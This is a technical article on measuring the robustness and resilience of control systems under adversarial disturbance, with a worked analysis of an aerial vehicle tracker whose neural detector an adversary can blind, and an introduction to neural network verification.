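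Measuring damage has a practical advantage, because an operator who cannot see the attack may still be able to watch the deviation. Huang and colleagues suggest that a defender who keeps the deviation within the computed bound can count on recovery. But this only helps if the peak comes early enough for the defender to act. Although their formula uses the peak during the attack, they seem to have used the peak over the whole run in their tracker experiment, because in five of the six unrecovered tracks the published peak equals the deviation at the last step. The choice makes no difference for the car, but it would if the deviation instead grew by 10% at every calm step. A deviation of 0.075 at the end of the attack would then reach 0.1 at the deadline. The formula would give a peak of 0.075, while the whole-run version would give 0.1, which is reached too late to intervene.

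### Why the difference vanishes for a single step

Huang and colleagues find that their two definitions coincide for a network that maps one image to one answer. Such a network has a single step, so its peak, final and total deviations are the same number, and both problems have the same constraint. Their objectives still differ, because one is an attack cost and the other is a deviation. Huang and colleagues remove this difference by setting the deviation of the output equal to the attack cost.

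That assumption holds for a car that starts at the centre and takes one step, since $x(1) = d(0)$. It is generally wrong for a neural network, where a tiny change to the pixels can change the output a lot. Without the assumption, the resilience problem is to find the smallest deviation that exceeds the tolerance. If the output can vary continuously, the answer is the tolerance for every network. The robustness problem still gives a useful answer, because the size of the disturbance needed to reach the tolerance depends on the network.

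Huang and colleagues call the equivalence somewhat counter-intuitive. They suggest treating the layers of the network as successive steps, so that resilience would depend on whether the values inside a layer stay close to their undisturbed values. They knew of no work that defined resilience for neural networks this way.

### The largest disturbance that leaves a requirement true

The largest tolerable disturbance, which Saoud and colleagues call resilience, can be written for any temporal-logic requirement as

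$$g(x) = \sup\{\varepsilon \ge 0 : \text{every path from } x \text{ with } |d(k)| \le \varepsilon \text{ satisfies the requirement}\}$$

with $g(x) = 0$ if even the undisturbed path violates it. A system gets no credit here for recovering from a failure unless the requirement asks for recovery.

As Saoud and colleagues point out, this value is also the least disturbance that breaks the requirement:

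$$g(x) = \inf\{\varepsilon \ge 0 : \text{some path from } x \text{ with } |d(k)| \le \varepsilon \text{ violates the requirement}\}$$

Raising $\varepsilon$ only adds paths, so the tolerated sizes form an interval that starts at 0, and both formulas give its upper end. For the requirement that $x(3)$ stay below 1, the upper end is 0.571, the minimum failure cost of the car under the peak measure. Huang and colleagues use this least-cost form for robustness, so their robustness is comparable to the resilience of Saoud and colleagues.

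The requirement can include recovery, for instance by demanding $|x(6)| \le 0.1$. But this definition allows wind at every step, and over six steps the gusts' combined effect on $x(6)$ can reach 1.97 times the size of one gust, so the car tolerates gusts of only 0.051. If the analyst allows wind only in the first three steps, the tolerated size is 0.457, the same as the least disturbance that prevents recovery in the problem above. The definition can therefore measure recovery in units of effort, provided that the allowed disturbance ends before the deadline.

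Saoud and colleagues contrast this value with the temporal-logic margin of a path, which leaves out the dynamics. The margin allows the same shift at every step, whereas gusts of size $\varepsilon$ can move the car by $\varepsilon$ at step 1, $1.5\,\varepsilon$ at step 2 and $1.75\,\varepsilon$ at step 3. The undisturbed car's margin of 1 therefore includes paths that are almost a metre off at step 1, although a gust of 0.571 cannot move the car that far in one step.

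They also mention a signed version for systems that fail without any disturbance. Such a system's score is minus the size of the largest disturbance under which every path still violates the requirement. For example, if the car had to reach 1 at step 3, it would score −0.571, because it would need gusts of size 0.571 to get there. The plain definition gives every failing system 0, so it doesn't distinguish systems that nearly meet the requirement from those that fall far short.

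### Exact values and bounds

For two requirements with the values $g_1$ and $g_2$, the rules of Saoud and colleagues for "and" and "or" are

$$g_{1\text{ and }2} = \min(g_1, g_2), \qquad g_{1\text{ or }2} \ge \max(g_1, g_2)$$

The rule for "or" is an inequality because a disturbance that breaks one requirement may help satisfy the other. In the example of the two boxes that share an edge, a slight push takes the state out of one box and into the other, so each box alone has the value 0 and the two together have 0.5.

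These rules determine what can be computed exactly. For linear systems, the exact formula applies to "in the target at step $N$". "In the safe set at every step" is an "and" over time, so its exact value is the smallest of the single-step values. "In the target at some step up to $N$" is an "or" over time, for which the same calculation gives only a lower bound.

The gap can be large. Suppose the car starts 1 metre off centre and has to pass over a strip between 0.2 and 0.55 metres off centre at step 1 or step 2. Without wind, it is at 0.5 at step 1 and 0.25 at step 2. A gust of just over 0.05 makes it miss the strip at step 1, and two gusts of just over 0.033 make it miss at step 2, so the rule gives a lower bound of 0.05. The true value is 0.075, because the adversary has to make the car miss at both steps. Pushing the car outwards to miss at step 1 also moves it further into the strip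 at step 2, so a stronger gust is then needed to push it out on the inner side.

Saoud and colleagues test their two methods for nonlinear systems on a model of one car following another. The first replaces the dynamics with linear upper and lower bounds and gives a resilience value of 0.0042. The second keeps the true dynamics and uses bisection with dReal, a program that checks whether nonlinear constraints can all hold at once. It gives 0.0121, nearly three times as much. Saoud and colleagues present the smaller value as a lower bound, but their proof has a gap because it multiplies bounds on the slope by the state, which reverses the inequality wherever an entry is negative. For the function $f(x) = x$ with slope bounds of 0.5 and 1.5, their lemma would imply that $f(-1)$ is at most −1.5, when it is −1. Since disturbances can be negative, the 0.0042 figure needs a separate check before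 anyone treats it as certified.

An exact method also depends on correct inputs. In another example, Saoud and colleagues consider nine rooms in a ring that start at 24 to 25 °C and must be at 21 to 22 °C after exactly three steps. They report that the outside temperature may vary by 2.23 °C in either direction. With the printed parameters, however, a building that starts with every room at 24 °C cools to 22.9, 21.9 and then 20.9 °C without any disturbance. The final temperature is below the target range, so the resilience is 0 by their definition.

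### How soon a property returns and how long it holds

Another line of work measures recovery by time, using signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for real-valued signals. Ait Si, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications*, describe a framework by Chen, Smolka and colleagues that combines recoverability, meaning how quickly a system recovers from a failure, with durability, meaning how well it avoids failures afterwards. If the disturbance ends at step $u$, one simple way to write the two quantities for a property $p$ is

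$$r = \min\{j \ge 0 : p \text{ holds at step } u+j\}$$

$$q = \text{the number of steps in a row, from } u+r \text{ on, at which } p \text{ holds}$$

If $p$ means being within 0.1 of the centre, the car needs three steps to recover from a deviation of 0.8 and five to recover from 3.2, and then stays there as long as the air is calm. The analyst had to choose the deadline in Huang and colleagues' problem, but here it is part of the solution. The analyst can still compute a worst case. With three gusts of at most 0.4, the longest recovery takes three steps, and with gusts of up to 0.6 it takes four.

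Durability matters for systems that swing. Suppose a car steers back too hard, so that its positions after the attack are 0.8, 0.4, 0.05, −0.3 and −0.5. A check that looks only at the third position would count this car as recovered, but the car leaves the tolerance again at the next step, so $r$ is 2 and $q$ is only 1. The drawback of using two numbers is that they don't always give a ranking. There is no general answer to whether it is better to recover in two steps and hold for four or to recover in five and hold for fifty, so the analyst has to set a limit for each number.

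Ait Si and colleagues object that most work on recovery deals with rare, extreme events and doesn't quantify how much disturbance a system can handle. The two questions can indeed have opposite answers. Compare the car with a heavy van that keeps 80% of its distance from the centre at each step, but which the wind moves only a third as much:

| | Car | Van |
|---|---|---|
| Least peak gust that brings $x(3)$ to 1 | 0.571 | 1.23 |
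| Minimum unrecovered deviation, three calm steps | 0.8 | 0.195 |
| Steps to recover from a deviation of 0.8 | 3 | 10 |
| Least peak gust, over three steps, that prevents recovery in three more | 0.457 | 0.240 |

The van is more than twice as resilient as the car by Saoud and colleagues' definition with a limit on $x(3)$. It is clearly worse by the other measures because, although it is hard to push off course, it is slow to return.

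### Disruptions that call for a new plan

So far the system has followed fixed rules and only the adversary has had a choice. *Technical Report: Time-Bounded Resilience* (Ban Kirigin, Comer and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that can change their plans. It describes a state as a collection of timestamped facts, and it separates the rules the system may apply from the changes the outside world can impose on it. A system is resilient if it can complete its mission within the time limit despite up to $n$ disruptions chosen by an adversary.

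Their example is a researcher on the way to a conference. At 14:42 on the third day he is at Frankfurt airport, a two-hour flight to Dubrovnik leaves at 15:25, and the main event starts at noon on the fifth day. A disruption can affect the journey or change the conference arrangements, so the adversary may alter the goal itself, which none of the definitions above allow. Deviation from the original plan doesn't matter as long as he arrives in time. If there were three suitable flights and each disruption cancelled one before departure, he could cope with two disruptions but not three, so the minimum failure cost, counted in disruptions, would be 3.

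Replanning makes the check much harder. With one disruption, the question is whether there is a plan such that for every possible disruption there is a new plan that still works. Each further disruption adds another "for every" and another "there is". Ban Kirigin and colleagues prove that, for a class of systems that take a bounded number of actions per time step, the problem with $n$ disruptions is complete for level $2n+1$ of the polynomial hierarchy. The hierarchy is a series of complexity classes that starts with NP and adds one "for every" or "there is" at each level, and "complete" means the problem is as hard as any in its class.

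Huang and colleagues place both the robustness and resilience problems in NP, since their filter is deterministic. They show that the robustness problem is NP-hard by reducing the knapsack problem to it. For resilience, they cite only the general hardness of min-max problems. This argument is weaker because the maximum in their formula is taken over the few steps of a path that the solver has already chosen.

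### Choosing a controller to maximise resilience

All these checks take the controller as given. Ait Si and colleagues make it part of the optimisation. They keep the definition of Saoud and colleagues, but search for the largest disturbance and the controller settings together:

$$\max_{\varepsilon,\,\alpha}\ \varepsilon \quad \text{subject to every path with } |d(k)| \le \varepsilon \text{ under controller } \alpha \text{ satisfying the requirement}$$

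For the car, write the steering as a separate term, so that $x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + d(k)$ with $u(k) = -c\,x(k)$. The car has had $c = 0.5$ until now. The requirement needs more care once the solver can choose the controller. If the car fails only when $x(3) \ge 1$, a controller with a constant term could withstand any wind by steering far off the other side of the lane. The requirement must therefore become $|x(3)| < 1$, which gives:

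| Steering $c$ | Peak gust at which the car fails | Largest steering action at that gust | Minimum unrecovered deviation, three calm steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.571 | 0.429 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | none, it always recovers |

No controller can withstand gusts of 1 or more here, because the last gust comes after the last steering action.

For linear systems and linear controllers, Ait Si and colleagues turn the condition on infinitely many disturbances into a finite set of polynomial constraints. In their first case study, a robot starts at (0, 0.2) and must be in one box at step 2 and in another from step 4 to step 6. The best controller they find tolerates a disturbance of 0.0686 in each coordinate at every step. The reformulation is exact, but they also call the solution exact, although they solve the problem with Ipopt, which searches for local optima. They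 confirm the limit for this controller by showing a path that leaves the required region under a stronger disturbance, but another controller might tolerate more.

For nonlinear systems, they sample disturbances at random and require the controller to handle only those, so the result can overstate how large a disturbance the controller tolerates. In a car-following task with a linear controller, the computed limit falls from 0.039 with 10 samples to 0.0367 with 100 and 0.0305 with 500. A few of their simulated paths still miss the target. With 100 samples, a quadratic controller tolerates a larger disturbance, but the paper reports it as 0.078 in the text and 0.045 in the plot caption.

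The motors may not be able to deliver strong steering. *Resilient and Effort-Optimal Controller Synthesis under Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ait Si, Das and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits the control action and maximises resilience within that limit. For a linear system whose controller is a sequence of actions fixed in advance, the problem becomes a linear programme, which solvers handle quickly and reliably. But a fixed sequence cannot react to the wind, so it can shift the set of possible paths but not narrow it. For the car, it can therefore do no better than the 0.333 in the first row of the table.

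They also reverse the question and define an effort metric, the smallest limit on the control action with which the system can still withstand a given disturbance. The effort is defined as 0 when no controller can meet the requirement even in calm conditions. This is the same score as for a task that needs no control action, so software that implements the metric should return infinity for impossible tasks instead.

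Ait Si and colleagues balance the two aims by maximising $w_1$ times the tolerated disturbance minus $w_2$ times the control limit. Adjusting the weights may not produce a compromise between them. For the car, full steering is best if $w_1$ is more than 1.5 times $w_2$, and no steering is best if $w_1$ is less than that. No choice of weights selects $c = 0.5$, although it tolerates far more wind than no steering and needs less than half the steering action of $c = 1$. A designer who wants a controller in between has to fix a limit on the steering and maximise resilience within that limit.

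## A worked case: a vehicle tracker with a neural detector

Huang and colleagues solved both problems for an aerial vehicle tracker. They published the attack cost and deviations of every attacked path in one scene, so a reader can repeat the optimisation by hand. Their paper, an early example first published in October 2020 and last revised in March 2024, builds on two shorter papers about the same kind of tracker. *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking* (2020) defines reliability as a yes-or-no property, which a tracker has if no adversary can move the track by more than a threshold. *Practical Verification of Neural Network Enabled State Estimation System for Robotics* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) then formulates robustness as an optimisation problem, and the longer paper adds resilience.

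### From aerial video to a track

The tracker follows a single vehicle through video taken from an aircraft. Six cameras together cover about 35 square kilometres and deliver a frame every 0.8 seconds. The dataset dates from 2009 and contains 1,025 frames, about half for training and half for testing. Each frame measures 12,000 by 10,000 pixels, so a pixel covers roughly half a metre of ground, and a vehicle takes up less than 10 by 10 pixels.

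A vehicle this small has hardly any recognisable shape, so the detector looks for movement. It aligns the previous four or five frames with the current one to cancel out the aircraft's motion, then combines them into a picture of the background. Pixels that differ enough from the background form blobs, and each blob may be a vehicle. Many blobs are not vehicles, because imperfect alignment, changes in the light and the apparent movement of tall buildings also produce differences.

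A convolutional neural network, a common type of network for images, then detects whether the window around each blob contains a moving vehicle. Its input is a window of 21 by 21 pixels from the current frame and the same window from the three previous frames. A blob larger than 20 by 20 pixels may contain several vehicles, and blobs very close together may all belong to one. In these cases, a second network examines a larger window of 45 by 45 pixels and marks the likely position of each vehicle.

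The detections go to a Kalman filter that estimates the vehicle's position and velocity. An operator marks a starting point, and the filter begins with a velocity of zero and a large uncertainty. At every step, it predicts the vehicle's position by assuming that the velocity hasn't changed, then finds the nearest detection. The gate admits this detection only if it lies within two standard deviations of the prediction. Otherwise the filter skips the update, and if skipped updates raise the sum of the variances above a preset limit, the tracker stops tracking the vehicle.

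Estimating velocity helps the tracker recover from a single error. In one test, an attack at step 8 made the filter switch to a car in the opposite lane, but by step 12 the track was back on the right vehicle. The false reading had shifted the estimated position without reversing the estimated direction of travel, so the next prediction continued in the original direction while the other car drove out of the gate.

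### The adversary's choices as a transition system

The adversary can change the image so that the first network misses a vehicle, but it can't create false detections or shift the detected positions of real vehicles. Huang and colleagues leave out position errors because they consider the tracker well protected against them. They also assume that the adversary knows the filter's parameters.

The difficulty of hiding a detection is the size of the change to its image, measured by a norm. Existing attack algorithms are run on the network to find a small change that works. One of these, DeepFool, repeatedly moves the image towards the nearest point at which the network's answer would change. Another, DeepConcolic, generates test images by a partly symbolic analysis of the network.

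They then describe the tracker as a transition system. A state consists of the filter's estimate and its covariance. Each candidate detection leads to a new state, namely the one that the filter reaches if it updates with that detection. Since the filter always takes the nearest detection, the adversary can make it take a farther one only by hiding all the nearer ones. If $\pi_i$ is the cost of hiding the $i$-th nearest detection, then

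$$\text{cost of making the filter take detection } j = \sum_{i<j} \pi_i$$

Suppose the gate contains three detections with the following distances and hiding costs:

| Detection | Distance from the prediction | Cost of hiding it | Cost of making the filter take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 12 | 5 | 6 |
| None | | | 11 |

The filter takes A by default, so this choice requires no interference from the adversary. In the last row, the adversary hides all three detections and the filter skips its update. The order of the detections depends on the prediction, which depends on the detections the filter took earlier. Reaching the same car can therefore require no interference on one path and a lot on another.

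This construction reduces infinitely many possible pixel changes to a few choices per step. It also shows why a stronger adversary may gain little. In another scene, hiding the three nearest detections required pixel changes totalling 10.47. Hiding one more raised the total to 20.58, but the track moved only a little further because the filter could still take only detections inside the gate.

### Listing every attacked path

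With a few choices per step and a short attack, a program can try every combination. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the tracker without an attack to get the nominal path.
2. Go to the state just before the attack starts and list the detections near the filter's prediction.
3. Run one filter step for each of them, and one with no detection if the adversary can hide them all. Record the cost of each choice.
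4. Repeat this from every new state until the attack ends, which produces a tree of paths.
5. Continue each path to the end of the run without further attacks, and compute its deviations from the nominal path.
6. Keep the paths that fail the property, and take the smallest attack cost among them for robustness or the smallest peak deviation for resilience.

Both problems use the same tree and differ only in the last step. In the experiments, a run has at most 20 steps, or about 16 seconds of video. The attack starts between steps 4 and 12 and spans one to four time intervals.

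The published algorithm divides the total cost of a path by the length of the attack, whereas the definition of robustness uses the total. Within one scene, this scales all costs by the same factor, so their ranking does not change. But an analyst who compares the optimum with a budget has to know whether the budget refers to the whole attack or to the average per step.

### Solving the problem by hand

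For one test scene, the algorithm produced 17 tracks, including the undisturbed one. The table lists them in order of attack cost and keeps their published numbers. The last two columns apply a tolerance of 120 to the cumulative deviation and a recovery tolerance of 1 to the final deviation.

| Track | Attack cost | Cumulative deviation | Peak deviation | Final deviation | Robustness | Recovery |
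|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | holds | yes |
| 10 | 3.10 | 24.75 | 14.53 | 0.01 | holds | yes |
| 11 | 6.81 | 530.24 | 53.65 | 53.65 | fails | no |
| 9 | 9.91 | 115.58 | 26.05 | 0.06 | holds | yes |
| 8 | 10.62 | 20.54 | 14.53 | 0.01 | holds | yes |
| 16 | 11.65 | 5467.95 | 936.98 | 936.98 | fails | no |
| 14 | 11.72 | 38.89 | 22.83 | 0.01 | holds | yes |
| 17 | 11.82 | 2430.17 | 220.95 | 210.13 | fails | no |
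| 6 | 12.56 | 138.37 | 29.91 | 0.06 | fails | yes |
| 15 | 12.61 | 5462.11 | 936.97 | 936.97 | fails | no |
| 3 | 12.63 | 7.23 | 4.42 | 0.01 | holds | yes |
| 7 | 13.27 | 50.95 | 29.91 | 0.01 | holds | yes |
| 13 | 18.53 | 58.47 | 27.44 | 0.01 | holds | yes |
| 2 | 19.44 | 103.17 | 26.62 | 0.07 | holds | yes |
| 5 | 20.01 | 138.59 | 30.51 | 0.06 | fails | yes |
| 4 | 20.15 | 5447.39 | 936.97 | 936.97 | fails | no |
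| 1 | 20.32 | 529.99 | 53.65 | 53.65 | fails | no |

The first failing track in the table solves the robustness problem. This is track 11, so the minimum failure cost is 6.81. The solution to the resilience problem is the lowest peak among the six tracks that don't recover. Tracks 11 and 1 share this peak, so the minimum unrecovered deviation is 53.65. Both values match the published optima.

Tracks 5 and 6 fail the robustness test but still count as recovered. Each drifts about 30 pixels from the nominal path and accumulates a deviation of about 138, which is over the tolerance, but then returns to within 0.06 of the path. At these tolerances, no track in the scene passes the robustness test but fails to recover, because every track that fails to recover also accumulates a deviation of more than 500.

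Huang and colleagues also report a representative track for each property, the one that comes closest to failing it. For robustness this is track 10, the highest-cost attack below 6.81 that does not cause a failure. For resilience it is track 5, which has the highest peak deviation below 53.65 from which the tracker recovers. No track in the scene peaks between 30.51 and 53.65, so the table doesn't show whether the tracker would recover from a deviation of 40.

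The paper's formula for the deviation compares the image patches around the two detections, but the published values can't come from that formula. Once both paths follow the same car, the patches are identical and the deviation would be exactly 0, yet the table contains values such as 0.01. The values are presumably distances in pixels between the filter's two position estimates, which still differ slightly because of an earlier error. On that reading, track 11 ends about 29 metres from the right vehicle and track 16 about 500 metres away.

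A higher-cost attack often does less damage. Track 3 has almost twice the cost of track 11 but barely disturbs the tracker. The cost of track 9 is the sum of the costs of tracks 10 and 11, which suggests that it combines their two attacks. If so, adding track 10's lower-cost attack protects the tracker from track 11's, since the tracker loses the vehicle for good on track 11 but recovers on track 9. Presumably track 10's attack shifts the prediction enough to change which detection the filter takes after track 11's attack. A search that adds one hidden detection at a time and keeps only the most damaging attacks so far could therefore miss the worst one.

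### How much the answers depend on the tolerances

The table also shows whether the choice of 120 matters. Raising the tolerance can only remove tracks from the list of failures, so the minimum failure cost stays the same or goes up:

| Tolerance on the cumulative deviation | Minimum failure cost | Cheapest failing track |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to just under 24.75 | 3.10 | 10 |
| From 24.75 to just under 530.24 | 6.81 | 11 |
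| From 530.24 to just under 5467.95 | 11.65 | 16 |
| 5467.95 or more | infinite | none |

The answer of 6.81 therefore holds over a wide range of tolerances. A tolerance of 30 or 500 would give the same answer as 120, although it would change whether several tracks with higher objective values pass. With a tolerance of 140, for example, tracks 5 and 6 would pass, but track 11 would still be the failing track with the lowest objective value.

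Any recovery tolerance from 0.07 to just under 53.65 pixels gives the published answer. A tolerance of 0.05 would count track 9 as unrecovered, because its final deviation is 0.06, and the minimum unrecovered deviation would fall from 53.65 to 26.05. But 0.05 pixels correspond to less than 3 centimetres on the ground, far less than the size of a vehicle.

The table gives the worst-violation form of the problem when read with a fixed budget. With a budget of 6, the adversary can reach only track 10, and the cumulative deviation is at most 24.75. The maximum rises to 530.24 with a budget of 10 and 5467.95 with a budget of 12. This last increase is about tenfold for a budget only a fifth larger, because track 16 comes within reach at 11.65. The minimum failure cost alone doesn't show this jump.

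### How hard the two problems are

Anyone can find the optimum for 17 tracks by reading a table, but the robustness problem is hard in general. Huang and colleagues show this using the knapsack problem, in which a traveller chooses items with known weights and values to carry as much value as possible within a weight limit. No known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time.

A traveller who chooses what to carry is also choosing what to leave behind. Suppose three items weigh 3, 4 and 5 kilograms and are worth 4, 5 and 7, and the bag holds 7 kilograms. The total weight is 12 kilograms, so the traveller must leave at least 5 kilograms behind and wants to give up as little value as possible. Leaving the third item gives up a value of 7, while leaving the other two gives up 9, so the traveller leaves the third.

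This choice can be rewritten as an attack on a tracker with one step per item. Each step has two detections. If the filter takes the nearer one, the deviation at that step is 0. If it takes the farther one, the deviation equals the item's weight. Hiding the nearer detection takes the adversary an effort equal to the item's value. With a tolerance of 4 on the cumulative deviation, the adversary needs a total deviation of at least 5, and the least effort that achieves this is 7. A fast algorithm for every robustness problem of this kind would therefore also solve every knapsack problem quickly.

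The printed proof attaches the item's value to the farther detection. The tracker's cost rule counts only the detections the adversary hides, so the attack's total would be zero. Moving the value to the nearer detection repairs the argument. The repaired proof covers transition systems of this type in general, but it doesn't show that real trackers are hard to check. In the constructed system, the deviation at one step doesn't affect the next, whereas a Kalman filter carries its errors forward.

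The problem also becomes easier if the analyst rounds deviations to whole pixels. A program can then record the path with the lowest objective value for each combination of state and cumulative deviation. For a tolerance of 120, it needs at most 122 entries per state, one for each total from 0 to 120 and one for all larger totals.

The general min-max result that the paper cites for resilience doesn't carry over to a transition system whose states and transitions are all listed. Let $D(q)$ be the deviation of state $q$ from the nominal path at the same step, and let $b(q)$ be the lowest peak deviation on any path to $q$. The starting state has $b = 0$, and for every later state during the attack

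$$b(q) = \max\Big(D(q),\ \min_{p \to q} b(p)\Big)$$

where the minimum covers all states $p$ with a transition to $q$. After the attack, the program simply passes on the lowest value of $b$ among the predecessors. The minimum unrecovered deviation is then the smallest $b$ among the final states that are still outside the recovery tolerance.

This is a bottleneck-path problem, like finding a mountain route whose highest pass is as low as possible. The program processes each transition once, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph. It needs to store only one number per state because, among paths to the same state, one with a lower peak so far is never worse. For robustness, however, a path with a lower objective value may have accumulated too little deviation to count as a failure later, so the program has to store paths with higher values as well.

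For the actual tracker, both problems take a lot of computation for a more basic reason, which is that the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the attack. The program has to generate the states itself by running the filter. Two different sequences of detections almost never lead to exactly the same estimate, so the paths hardly ever merge and the graph remains a tree. The time to examine the tree is proportional to its number of states. With three choices at each step, there are 81 paths after four attacked steps, 59,049 after ten and about 3.5 billion after twenty. The published experiments avoid this growth by keeping the attacks short.

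### A redesigned tracker

Huang and colleagues proposed two improvements based on the failing tracks. The first is a runtime monitor, a small program that checks the filter's uncertainty about the position. Without an attack, this uncertainty falls smoothly until it settles. If the adversary hides every detection in the gate, the filter has to skip its update and the uncertainty rises, so the monitor raises an alarm. To avoid the alarm, the adversary has to leave the filter another car to follow.

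The other improvement keeps the target's filter from switching to those cars. The new tracker runs additional Kalman filters on the vehicles around the target. At each step, it computes how well every detection fits every track, then pairs them one by one, starting with the best match and assigning each detection to only one track. If the adversary hides the target, the nearby cars already belong to other filters, so the target's filter follows its predicted path without an update. When the attack stops, it can pick up the target again.

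The tracker starts a new filter when an unassigned detection near the target is close to an unassigned detection from the previous frame. It drops a filter once the vehicle that filter is tracking is far from the target.

Huang and colleagues applied both changes to the scene with 17 tracks. The monitor exposes the tracks with missing detections, the additional filters prevent the switches to other cars, and only the undisturbed track remains. The published results and the values that follow from the formulas are:

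| | Original tracker | Redesigned tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum failure cost, as published | 6.81 | infinite |
| Minimum unrecovered deviation, as published | 53.65 | 53.65 |
| Minimum unrecovered deviation, from the formula | 53.65 | infinite |

The infinite failure cost makes an alarm count as complete protection, even though the alarm doesn't bring back the hidden vehicle and still needs a response. The same alarm goes off when the detector misses a vehicle without any attack, so its value depends on how often that happens. The additional filters work well on straight roads, but on a bend the straight-line motion prediction drifts away from the vehicle, which makes a wrong match more likely.

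Huang and colleagues report no improvement in resilience. They explain that once the tracker has switched to the wrong vehicle, it has lost the history of the right one, and a Kalman filter cannot find that vehicle again. To recover, the tracker would need more information, such as each vehicle's appearance or a map of the roads.

This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't justify the published value. If the redesign leaves no attacked path, the resilience problem has nothing to minimise over, and its value is infinite, like the failure cost. The figure of 53.65 instead describes what would happen if something still pushed the redesigned tracker that far off course. To test that, an analyst could start the tracker from a displaced estimate, or on the wrong vehicle, and check whether it returns. The optimisation problem would then need to constrain the starting deviation instead of the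 attack.

### Why 6.81 is not a guarantee

The enumeration covers every choice of detections in the model, but the hiding costs are only upper bounds, since they come from attack algorithms. An optimum above the threshold therefore does not establish the guarantee stated by Huang and colleagues that "no attacker can succeed with less cost" than the threshold. If a better algorithm could produce track 11 at a cost of 4, the tracker would fail within a budget of 5, even though it would pass the check with the published costs.

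The value of 6.81 is therefore an upper bound on the true minimum. Replacing each attack cost with a certified lower bound on the cost of hiding that detection would make the result of the same enumeration a proven lower bound on that minimum, because lowering individual costs cannot raise the optimum.

Even the upper bound assumes that the hiding costs are independent. The detector uses windows of 21 by 21 pixels, so two vehicles less than 21 pixels apart have overlapping windows, and a change that hides one may hide or reveal the other. The network also uses each frame again in the next three steps, as part of the background, so a change at one step can affect later detections. The transition system leaves out this effect. To confirm that track 11 is a real failure, someone would have to run the altered frames through the whole detector and check that the tracker still follows the wrong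 car.

The check also omits an adversary who creates false vehicles. This is a serious omission, since Wu and colleagues severely degraded their trackers by flooding them with spurious boxes. It leaves out shifted positions too, although the second network, which estimates positions, could get them wrong.

Finally, the numbers come from a single scene. On a busier road, the gate would contain more vehicles, and the adversary might be able to switch the track to one of them with a smaller attack. If the target were alone on the road, hiding it would leave the filter with no detections, and the result would depend on how far it strayed from a straight line before the attack ended.

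## Bounding the neural network inside the problem

The tracker's attack costs are only upper bounds. To rule out a cheaper attack, the analyst has to know what the network can output for every image within a given range. Let $f(x)$ be the network's score for "vehicle" minus its score for "no vehicle". The least cost of hiding the vehicle in an image $x_0$ is

$$\min_x\ \lVert x-x_0\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x)\le 0$$

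The constraint is the hard part, because $f$ may combine thousands of non-linear units. An analyst can treat it in three ways:

- An attack searches for an image that satisfies the constraint. Any such image gives an upper bound on the minimum.
- An exact encoding translates the network into constraints that a solver can process. It gives the minimum itself, provided the solver finishes.
- A relaxation uses simpler constraints that allow every output the network can produce, and some that it can't. Its minimum is never above the true one, so it is a certified lower bound.

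A network with one input and two units is enough to compare them:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x+0.5) - \text{ReLU}(x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1$$

ReLU, the most common non-linear unit, returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. The property to check is that $f$ never exceeds 0.6. The property holds because $f$ is 0 up to $x=-0.5$, rises to 0.5 at $x=0$ and stays at 0.5 from then on.

A typical attack starts at some point and follows the slope of $f$ upwards. From $x=-0.3$ it climbs to 0.5 and stops. From $x=-0.8$ it doesn't move, because the slope there is zero. Neither run finds a violation or proves that none exists. Attacks on larger networks can miss real violations in the same way. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a set of 60 test problems, some with counterexamples designed to be hard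 for gradient attacks to find. A simple baseline tool that relies on such an attack found none of them, while the competition's winner found 45.

### Encoding a ReLU unit

Let $z$ be the input of a ReLU unit and $y$ its output, and suppose that $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$. If $l$ is at least 0, the unit always passes its input through and $y=z$. If $u$ is at most 0, then $y=0$. In both cases the unit is stable and needs no special treatment. An unstable unit, with $l<0<u$, can be on or off, and a variable $a$ that is either 0 or 1 records which:

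$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le u\,a,\qquad y\le z-l\,(1-a),\qquad a\in\{0,1\}$$

When $a=1$, the second and fourth constraints force $y=z$, and when $a=0$, the first and third force $y=0$. All the constraints are linear except that $a$ must be an integer, so the network becomes a mixed-integer linear programme, a standard type of problem with mature solvers.

In the example, $x+0.5$ ranges from −0.5 to 1.5 and $x$ from −1 to 1, so both units are unstable and there are four combinations of on and off. With both off, $f$ is 0. With only the first on, $f=x+0.5$, which is at most 0.5 because $x$ can't be positive. With both on, $f$ is 0.5. The fourth combination is impossible, since $x$ would have to be below −0.5 and above 0. The exact maximum is therefore 0.5, and the property holds.

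Each additional unstable unit can double the number of combinations, so 30 units can produce more than a billion. Solvers skip most combinations, but in the worst case the solving time still grows exponentially. A solver that runs out of time can still report the best lower bound it has proved so far.

### The triangle relaxation

The relaxation lets $a$ take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating $a$ from the constraints leaves

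$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

On a graph of $y$ against $z$, these three lines enclose a triangle with corners at $(l,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(u,u)$. The true ReLU follows the two lower edges, and the rest of the triangle is slack. A linear programme can use these constraints to bound the whole network quickly, even with many units.

For the first unit in the example, the upper edge is $0.75(x+1)$. The second unit enters $f$ with a minus sign, so its lower edges matter, and its output is at least $\max(0,x)$. Together they give

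$$f(x)\le 0.75\,(x+1)-\max(0,x)$$

The right-hand side is largest at $x=0$, where it equals 0.75. This is above 0.6, so the relaxation doesn't prove the property. It doesn't refute the property either, because the actual value at $x=0$ is 0.5.

It does prove the property on a smaller range. If $x$ may differ from 0 by at most $r$, and $r$ is above 0.5, the same calculation gives a bound of $(0.5+r)/2$, which is at most 0.6 when $r$ is at most 0.7. The certified distance is the largest radius for which a verifier proves the property. Here it is 0.7, although the property holds at any distance. An analyst usually finds the certified distance by bisection, since most verifiers only report whether they can prove the property for a given radius.

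### Propagating linear bounds

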